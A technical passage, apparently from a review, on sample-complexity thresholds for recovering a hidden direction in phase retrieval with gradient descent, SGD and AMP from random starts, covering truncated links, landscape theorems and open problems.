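| Sarao Mannelli and colleagues | Squared loss | – | 13.8 | By about 7 |
| Bonnaire and colleagues | Normalized, c = 1 | 1.13 | 6.55 | Up to about 3.5; 5.5 if first held on the equator |
| Maillard and colleagues | Normalized, c = 0.01 | – | About 4 | About 4, if first held on the equator |
| Montanari and Wang | GeLU neuron, Huber loss | 4.35 | 6.0 | About 6 |
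| Montanari and Wang | Quad neuron, Huber loss | 2.0 | 3.6 | About 3.6 |

The neuron experiments agree with the limit without any phase on the equator. One likely reason is that their early advantage is small. For GeLU, it exists only between 4.35 and 6.0, and most of it is gone after ten steps, when the threshold is 5.85. For the normalized loss with c = 1, by contrast, it extends from 1.13 to 6.55. Montanari and Wang note that runs at moderate d could still succeed somewhat below their predicted threshold.

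### Why the neuron needs twelve times the minimum

A spectral method can achieve weak recovery from n/d = 1/2, a twelfth of what the GeLU neuron needs. The theory accounts for the difference. The equation for the informative eigenvalue is the same as for a spectral matrix

(1/n) Σ T(y_i, ζ_i) x_i x_iᵀ,

where the ζ_i are random numbers independent of the data. Gradient descent thus acts as a spectral method, but its function T is a by-product of the loss, the activation, the step size and the early overfitting. The ratio of 1/2 requires the best possible T, and in general gradient descent produces a different one.

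A very short starting vector avoids the overfitting. If the activation and its slope both vanish at zero, as they do for Quad, the gradient stays negligible for any fixed number of steps. Gradient descent then begins as power iteration, as it did for the squared loss, but with T(y) = min(y, 1). Solving the threshold equations for this T gives n/d ≈ 2.1, which is about four times the minimum but well below the 3.6 predicted for the same neuron from a start of length one.

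The theory extends to networks with many neurons and data with several hidden directions. In a wide network, the lowest eigenvalues of the Hessian are close to those of separate blocks, one for each neuron, with an error inversely proportional to the width. The predicted threshold for the network is the lowest among its neurons. Gradient descent learns some of the hidden directions in a fixed number of steps, while learning the others depends on the Hessian. For example, if the response is a generic symmetric function of two projections z₁ and z₂, gradient descent quickly finds the direction of their sum. Exchanging z₁ and z₂ changes the sign of their difference but leaves the response the same, so on average the response does not push gradient descent in the direction of the difference.

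### A delayed drop in test error

The two phases of the descent are visible in the test loss, which is measured on new samples. In a run with the GeLU neuron at d = 5,000 and n/d = 17.5, the training loss fell at once, while the test loss stayed near its initial value and the overlap near zero. After about 80 steps, the overlap rose, the test loss dropped, and both losses settled near 0.6. Machine learning researchers call such a late improvement on new data "grokking".

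The neuron fits the noise in its samples in the first phase, then follows the informative eigenvector of the Hessian in the second. Close to the threshold, the corresponding eigenvalue barely separates from the bulk, so the second phase starts later. In runs at d = 5,000 with a step size of 0.5, the drop came after about 300 steps at n/d = 10 and about 100 at n/d = 15. At n/d = 5, below the threshold, the overlap never rose. At n/d = 50, the neuron learned quickly and the training and test losses stayed close together, because so much data leaves little noise to fit.

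### Better starts and noisier steps

In Montanari and Wang's simulations, the GeLU neuron needed about a fifth as much data with the best spectral start as with a random start. At d = 4,000, it needed about 5,000 samples instead of about 24,000. The spectral start already has a positive overlap with the signal, so gradient descent does not have to find the signal while the neuron overfits.

A cruder spectral start also helps. Bonnaire and colleagues started descent from the Hessian's lowest eigenvector at a random point, which uses the early curvature before descent can destroy it. With their normalized loss, full recovery began near n/d = 2.14. Between 1.13 and 2.14, the runs ended at minima that only partly overlapped with the signal, so bad minima also exist away from the equator.

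A larger overlap does not always make success more likely. In *Stochasticity helps to navigate rough landscapes*, Mignacco, Urbani and Zdeborová (2021) ran gradient descent on the squared loss at d = 1,000 and n/d = 2, using one dataset and 50 warm starts at each of three initial overlaps, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8. Every run that started at 0.8 reached the signal by time 10. Some runs that started at 0.5 or 0.65 climbed to 0.8 but then stayed there for a long time. A likely explanation is that these estimates had fitted part of the noise on the way to 0.8, while a fresh start at 0.8 had not.

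Noise in the descent can help the estimate leave such places. Mignacco and colleagues compared full-batch gradient descent with SGD that reuses its samples, drawing half of them at random at each step, and with a persistent version of SGD, in which each sample stays in or out of the batch for a while before switching. With very small steps, ordinary SGD becomes gradient flow because successive batches average out, but the persistent version remains noisy.

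At n/d = 3 and d = 1,000, from an initial overlap of 0.2, 9% of gradient descent runs had found the signal by time 1,000, compared with 30% of ordinary SGD runs and 99% of persistent SGD runs. In the persistent runs, samples switched after an average of one time unit, or 100 steps.

SGD's noise suits this problem because the data are noiseless. Every sample has zero loss at the signal, so the signal minimizes the loss on every batch and the noise vanishes there. A bad minimum of the full loss is usually not a minimum of the loss on half the samples. For persistent SGD, intermediate batch sizes and switching times worked best. Langevin dynamics also did best at an intermediate temperature, but its noise does not vanish at the signal, so Mignacco and colleagues had to switch it off near the end.

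The advantage also appeared from random starts. At n/d = 2.5 and dimensions from 100 to 2,500, the median run of persistent SGD recovered the signal, and its recovery time was consistent with growth like log d. The median run of gradient descent stalled at an overlap that decreased as d grew. Mignacco and colleagues suggest that SGD has a lower threshold than gradient descent from a random start. But they tested dimensions at which gradient descent also succeeds well below its predicted threshold, so their results do not show whether n/d = 2.5 would still be enough for persistent SGD at much larger d.

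## Phase retrieval with data proportional to the dimension: what has been proved

In 2020, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues listed as an open question whether gradient descent from a random start solves phase retrieval with order d samples. Their replica calculation suggested that it does once n/d exceeds about 13.8. Mathematicians have since proved that it does for a truncated link, which stops growing once z² is large, and that AMP from a random start reaches the thresholds known for a spectral start. For the original squared loss and link z², the best theorem for gradient descent still requires more than order d samples.

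| Method, from a random start | Link | Loss | Samples | Steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-batch gradient flow | z² | Correlation | Far fewer than d log d | – | No weak recovery |
| Full-batch gradient flow | Truncated | Correlation | Order d | No bound | Weak recovery |
| Gradient descent, tiny start | Truncated | Squared | Order d | Order log d | Exact recovery |
| Gradient descent | z² | Squared | d log¹³ d | Order log d | Exact recovery |
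| AMP | z² | – | n/d above 1/2 | Order log d | Weak recovery |
| AMP | z² | – | n/d above 1.13 | Order log d | Any fixed accuracy |

The first three rows come from *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (Kovačević, Ji and colleagues, 2026). The fourth is Chen and colleagues' 2018 theorem.

### How one large response misdirects the flow

Kovačević and colleagues begin with the correlation loss −(1/n) Σ y_i σ(x_i·θ) on the unit sphere, the setting in which Ben Arous and colleagues had studied one-pass SGD. For the link z², gradient flow obeys

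dθ/dt = Aθ − (θᵀAθ)θ, with A = (2/n) Σ y_i x_i x_iᵀ.

This is the equation of the spiked matrix problem with A in place of M, so a random start leads to the top eigenvector of A. On average, A has the value 6 along the signal and 2 in every other direction, so with unlimited data the flow would find the signal.

With limited data, a single sample can outweigh the signal in A. The largest of the n responses is about 2 log n, and its vector x has squared length close to d. In the direction of x, this sample contributes about 4d(log n)/n to A, and the other samples add about 2. To leading order, the total exceeds 6 when n is below d log n. The top eigenvector of A then points along x, whose overlap with the signal is only √(2 log n/d), or about 0.05 at d = 10,000 and n = 100,000.

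Kovačević and colleagues prove that if n/(d log d) tends to zero, the final overlap of the flow tends to zero as well. Their proof multiplies A by n/2 and splits it into three parts. The entry along the signal is at most 4n, while the block acting on the perpendicular directions has an eigenvalue of at least d log n. The vector q that links the two parts has squared length of order nd. The top eigenvector can contain the signal only to the extent that q mixes the two parts, so its squared overlap is at most of order

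nd/(d log n)² = n/(d log² n),

which tends to zero.

In their simulations, the ratio n/d needed to reach a given squared overlap between 0.1 and 0.5 grew in proportion to log d. This growth is easy to miss in practice because log d only doubles as d goes from 1,000 to 1,000,000.

### Truncating the link

Kovačević and colleagues fix this by bounding the responses. They replace z² with a smooth function that equals z² up to a cutoff K and is constant once z² exceeds 2K. Their model generates responses from this truncated function, but ordinary phase retrieval data can be converted to this form by truncating each observed z² in the same way. A single sample then contributes at most order Kd/n to A, whatever the dimension.

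With the truncated link, the matrix that drives the flow depends on the current estimate:

A(θ) = (2/n) Σ y_i φ((x_i·θ)²) x_i x_iᵀ,

where φ equals 1 up to K and falls to 0 at 2K. The theorem requires K to be a large enough constant and n to be at least CK⁴d, for an unspecified constant C. With probability tending to one, the absolute overlap then ends above

1 − C(e^(−K/2) + (d/n)^(1/5)).

The proof first controls A(θ) for all θ. The factor φ matters only for samples with (x_i·θ)² > K. For a fixed θ, about 0.5% of the samples satisfy this condition at K = 8, but the flow's estimate depends on the data, so more samples might satisfy it there. As θ ranges over the sphere, the samples that satisfy the condition form at most (en/d)^(cd) different subsets, for some constant c. When n/d is large, this is far fewer than the 2ⁿ possible subsets, and a union bound shows that only a small share of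 the samples satisfies the condition for any θ. The top eigenvalue of A(θ) is therefore close to 6 for every θ, the others are at most about 2, and the top eigenvector is close to the signal, which means that a BBP transition holds over the whole sphere.

The second part of the proof rules out the other eigenvectors. The flow lowers the loss and converges to a stationary point θ, which must be an eigenvector of A(θ). If θ is the top eigenvector, it lies close to the signal or its negative. At any other eigenvector, the gap between 6 and 2 creates a downhill direction, and the set of starts that lead to such points has volume zero on the sphere.

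This argument gives no bound on the time, because the error in A(θ) is larger than the initial overlap by a factor of order √d. The guaranteed accuracy is also modest, since even with C = 1 the term (d/n)^(1/5) falls to 0.1 only at n/d = 100,000. The simulations gave much better results. With K = 8, the curves of overlap against n/d for different dimensions nearly coincided except at small n/d, as expected if a fixed ratio is enough.

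### What reusing the data contributes

The truncated link still has information exponent 2, so the lower bound of Ben Arous and colleagues applies. One-pass SGD therefore needs at least order d log d samples on the same loss and sphere, while full-batch gradient flow needs only order d.

In one-pass SGD with exponent 2, each doubling of the overlap takes order d fresh samples. A random start needs about ½ log₂ d doublings, or between six and seven at d = 10,000. A full-batch method can use the same samples for every doubling. This gain differs from that of using each sample twice, which works by lowering the exponent and cannot help when the link is even.

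Reusing samples can also do harm, as it does when the link is not truncated. A sample with an unusually large response disturbs one-pass SGD in a single step, but it pushes full-batch descent in the same direction at every step, and the effect compounds. Full-batch descent on the correlation loss therefore improves on one-pass SGD only when truncation limits this effect.

The proved advantage is only a factor of log d. The lower bound for one-pass SGD covers step sizes up to order 1/d, and no such bound yet covers every batch size and step-size schedule. The constant in the full-batch theorem is also large. At K = 8, K⁴ is 4,096, while log d is only about 14 at d = 1,000,000. Kovačević and colleagues note that a finer analysis reduces K⁴ to K^2.01, which is about 65 at K = 8. The evidence for an advantage at realistic dimensions therefore comes from the simulations.

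### Exact recovery from a tiny start

The third theorem concerns the squared loss

(1/2n) Σ (σ(x_i·θ) − y_i)², with σ(z) = min(z², K),

and lets the length of θ vary. Gradient descent starts at a uniformly random point on a sphere of radius d⁻¹⁵. If n is at least CK⁴d and the step size η is at most a constant divided by K², a search phase of at most order (log d)/η steps is enough. After it, the squared distance to θ* or −θ* has a bound that shrinks by a constant factor per step. The probability of success is at least 1 − 2/d². Kovačević and colleagues describe this as the first such guarantee for standard full-batch gradient descent at fixed n/d in a model with exponent 2.

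The search is easy to analyse because gradient descent from a very short vector again begins as power iteration. Each step multiplies θ by I + ηA, where A now contains the truncated responses. Truncation makes the top eigenvector of A informative but hardly changes the average of A. At K = 8, this average is 5.80 along the signal and 1.98 in the other directions.

We can estimate how small the start must be by ignoring the sampling noise and using the values 6 and 2. The signal part catches up with the rest after about (log d)/(8η) steps. By then the estimate has grown by a factor of about d^(1/4), so a starting length well below d^(−1/4) should be enough. Kovačević and colleagues say that a longer argument would allow a larger start than d⁻¹⁵, and they used 1/d² in their experiments.

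Most of the search goes into growing the estimate to its proper length. For d = 10,000 and η = 0.1/K² with K = 8, the same rough calculation gives about 740 steps to find the direction. The signal part reaches order one after about 2,500 steps if the starting length is 1/d², and after about 15,000 if it is d⁻¹⁵.

Once the direction is nearly right, the proof shows that the angle to the signal stays small while the length grows to a constant. This part compares the empirical gradient with the population gradient at all relevant points at once, which is possible with order d samples because the link is bounded. Near the signal, the proof uses one-point strong convexity, the condition that

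∇f(θ)·(θ − θ*) ≥ α‖θ − θ*‖²

for some constant α > 0. A gradient step changes the squared distance to the signal by −2η∇f(θ)·(θ − θ*) + η²‖∇f(θ)‖². Under this condition, the distance therefore shrinks by a constant factor if η is small.

To prove the condition, we write σ(x_i·θ) − σ(x_i·θ*) as a slope times x_i·(θ − θ*). The gradient is then θ − θ* multiplied by a matrix of the form (1/n) Σ σ′σ′ x_i x_iᵀ, where the two slopes are taken at different points. Near the signal and for large K, the expected value of this matrix has eigenvalues of about 12 along the signal and 4 in the other directions. Truncation keeps any single sample from dominating the matrix.

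The experiments used K = 8 and n/d = 10. The number of steps needed to reach a given squared overlap between 0.1 and 0.5 grew in proportion to log d.

### Why the proof does not cover the original link

Liu, Wang and Wu (2023) proved in *The Local Landscape of Phase Retrieval Under Limited Samples* that, without truncation, one-point convexity fails very close to the signal. The cause is again a sample with a very large response b². Suppose b = x·θ* is positive and x·θ lies between −b and 0, so the estimate has the wrong sign on this sample. Because the response b² does not depend on the sign of b, the sample's gradient pushes x·θ toward −b, away from the signal.

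Moving θ from θ* against the direction of x until x·θ = −b/2 puts it at a distance of 1.5b/√d from θ*. For the usual squared loss, the one sample then contributes −b²d/(4n) times the squared distance to the left-hand side of the condition, and the others contribute about 2 times the squared distance. With b² = 2 log n, the total is negative when n is below (d log n)/4. At d = 10,000, the total is negative for n/d below about 2.5, at a distance of about 0.07 from the signal.

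Liu and colleagues show that this failure is confined to a small region around the signal. If n/d tends to infinity, however slowly, one-point strong convexity holds from a fixed distance down to a distance that tends to zero, so gradient descent that enters this range reaches an error that tends to zero. If n/d is fixed but large enough, the same theorem gives one-point strong convexity down to a small constant distance. The theorem does not cover points closer to the signal in either case.

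Liu and colleagues also report that, outside a neighbourhood of the signal, order d samples are enough to rule out bad minima and saddles without a downhill direction. The volume argument used for the truncated link should apply here, so gradient flow from almost every start would end in that neighbourhood. This would give weak recovery for the original squared loss at a large enough fixed n/d, but with no bound on the time. No one has yet proved that plain gradient descent recovers the signal exactly in order log d steps.

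The negative theorem for the correlation loss does not suggest that such a proof is impossible. The correlation loss keeps falling as the estimate moves towards the sample with the largest response. Under the squared loss, that sample contributes nothing to the gradient once (x·θ)² equals its response. This requires an estimate of length only √(2 log n/d), so the sample's influence should be temporary.

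Cai, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly optimal bounds for the global geometric landscape of phase retrieval*, proved that order d log d samples make the whole landscape of the original loss benign. This was a step towards solving an open problem of Sun, Qu and Wright, who had suggested that order d might be enough. In an April 2026 version of *Phase retrieval and matrix sensing via benign and overparametrized nonconvex optimization* (2025), McRae writes that there is some evidence for order d but no rigorous proof. McRae avoids the logarithm in the sample size by replacing the vector θ with a d × p matrix X and fitting each response with ‖Xᵀx_i‖². With p of order log d, order d samples are enough to exclude bad minima.

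A simpler version of McRae's condition shows why the extra columns help. If the other quantities take their Gaussian averages, the landscape is benign when the largest eigenvalue of (1/n) Σ y_i x_i x_iᵀ is below p + 3. This matrix is half of A. The largest eigenvalue of its average is 3, but one large response can raise the largest eigenvalue of the matrix itself to about 1 + 2d(log n)/n. At fixed n/d, this grows like log d, so the condition requires p to grow at the same rate. In simulations with d = 50, using 100 random problems per setting, p = 3 recovered the signal every time, while smaller p failed on some of the same problems.

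According to *Phase retrieval via overparametrized nonconvex optimization* (McRae, 2025), a constant p is enough for the amplitude loss, which gives large responses less weight. It is unclear whether p = 1 is also enough for this loss. The smoothed amplitude loss of Cai and colleagues needs no extra columns. All these theorems describe the landscape, so they do not show that a random start needs only order log d steps.

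### AMP from a random start

The theorems for gradient descent show that some fixed ratio n/d is enough, but they do not give its value. For AMP, the exact ratios are known. Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that AMP from a random start achieves weak recovery above n/d = 1/2 and reaches any fixed accuracy above about 1.13, in on the order of log n steps.

This version of AMP replaces the unknown sign of x_i·θ* with its average given the current estimate. This average is a tanh function. After each step, the estimate is approximately ρ_tθ* plus Gaussian noise with the same norm as θ*. The overlap is therefore ρ_t/√(1 + ρ_t²), which is close to ρ_t near the equator, where ρ_t is small.

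Near the equator, the tanh is almost linear, and AMP weights each sample by (y_i − 1)/√(2n/d). Let z be a standard Gaussian, standing for x_i·θ*. The average of z²(z² − 1) is 3 − 1 = 2, so the signal part is multiplied by (n/d) · 2/√(2n/d) = √(2n/d). The average of z²(z² − 1)² is 15 − 6 + 1 = 10, and half of this gives the variance of the noise:

ρ_{t+1} ≈ √(2n/d) ρ_t + φ_t, where φ_t is Gaussian with variance about 5/d.

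The growth factor exceeds 1 exactly when n/d exceeds 1/2. It is √1.2 ≈ 1.095 at n/d = 0.6 and √2 ≈ 1.414 at n/d = 1.

In the first phase, the overlap |ρ_t| grows from about n^(−1/2) to about n^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors, or from 0.01 to 0.1 at n = 10,000. The noise is at first larger than the overlap, so the proof must rule out a long series of cancellations. It uses the block argument that Li and colleagues had developed for the spiked matrix.

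If we divide out the later growth, the noise adds up to a Gaussian variable with variance 5/(d(2n/d − 1)). For the table, we extrapolate the linear recursion until the overlap is of order one, using typical sizes for both the initial overlap and the accumulated noise.

| n/d | Growth per step | Accumulated noise | Steps at d = 10,000 | Steps at d = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.095 | 5.0/√d | 33 | 58 |
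| 1 | 1.414 | 2.2/√d | 11 | 17 |

At n/d = 0.6, the initial overlap contributes 1/26 of the total variance, so the final sign matches the initial sign in about 56% of runs, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance.

In the second phase, the overlap is much larger than the noise and grows by at least a constant factor per step until it is of order one. In the third, the noise no longer matters and ρ_t² follows a deterministic recursion called state evolution. For n/d between 1/2 and 1.13, this recursion converges to a positive value, and the final overlap rises to about 0.92 as n/d approaches 1.13. Above 1.13, the recursion has no positive fixed point, and ρ_t² grows by a factor of at least about (n/d)/1.13 per step while the overlap tends to 1.

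In its first two phases, AMP also computes a spectral start, so it needs no separate spectral step. A fixed point of the linearized recursion is an eigenvector of the matrix that the best spectral method for phase retrieval uses. However, AMP's tanh function still has to be designed for the model.

To analyze AMP beyond a fixed number of steps, Chen and colleagues generate independent Gaussian vectors and build both the path of AMP and a data matrix from them. The matrix has the correct distribution, and the first t steps depend on it in only about t directions. They must then bound the error left by AMP's correction term. A direct bound works only for a small multiple of log n steps, too few for the escape, so they subtract the main part of the error and bound the rest. Near the equator, each step multiplies this remainder by almost exactly 1, so it accumulates slowly instead of growing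 exponentially.

Between the two thresholds, the description stays valid for about n^(1/3)/log²⁰ n steps. If the constant is one, this exceeds one step only for n above about 10¹⁵³. The simulations still agree with the predicted overlaps at practical sizes, including for data with ±1 entries, which the proof does not cover.

### The missing constants for gradient descent

Gradient descent has no correction term, so describing it exactly requires the memory terms of DMFT. Chen and Shen (2025), in *Learning single index model with gradient descent*, derive such a description for a spectral start. The start depends on the same data as the later steps, so they relate gradient descent to a version of AMP with a spectral start. If the start lies in a region where the loss is well-conditioned and the path stays there, gradient descent converges exponentially fast. The DMFT equations then have a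 long-time limit, which gives the exact distribution of the final estimate. Their example is phase retrieval with a regularized squared loss and a large enough n/d.

This theory does not cover random starts. Chen and Shen point out that aligning with the signal from a random start takes order log n steps, more than existing versions of DMFT cover. The threshold of about 6.0 that Montanari and Wang calculate for a GeLU neuron has the same limitation.

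Kovačević and colleagues suggest using DMFT to find the exact threshold for gradient descent on the truncated link, and they leave open how long the flow on the sphere takes. Chen and colleagues also list the thresholds of other first-order methods from a random start as an open problem. Their proof for AMP handles the growing number of steps, but extending it to gradient descent would require controlling the memory terms that AMP's correction cancels.
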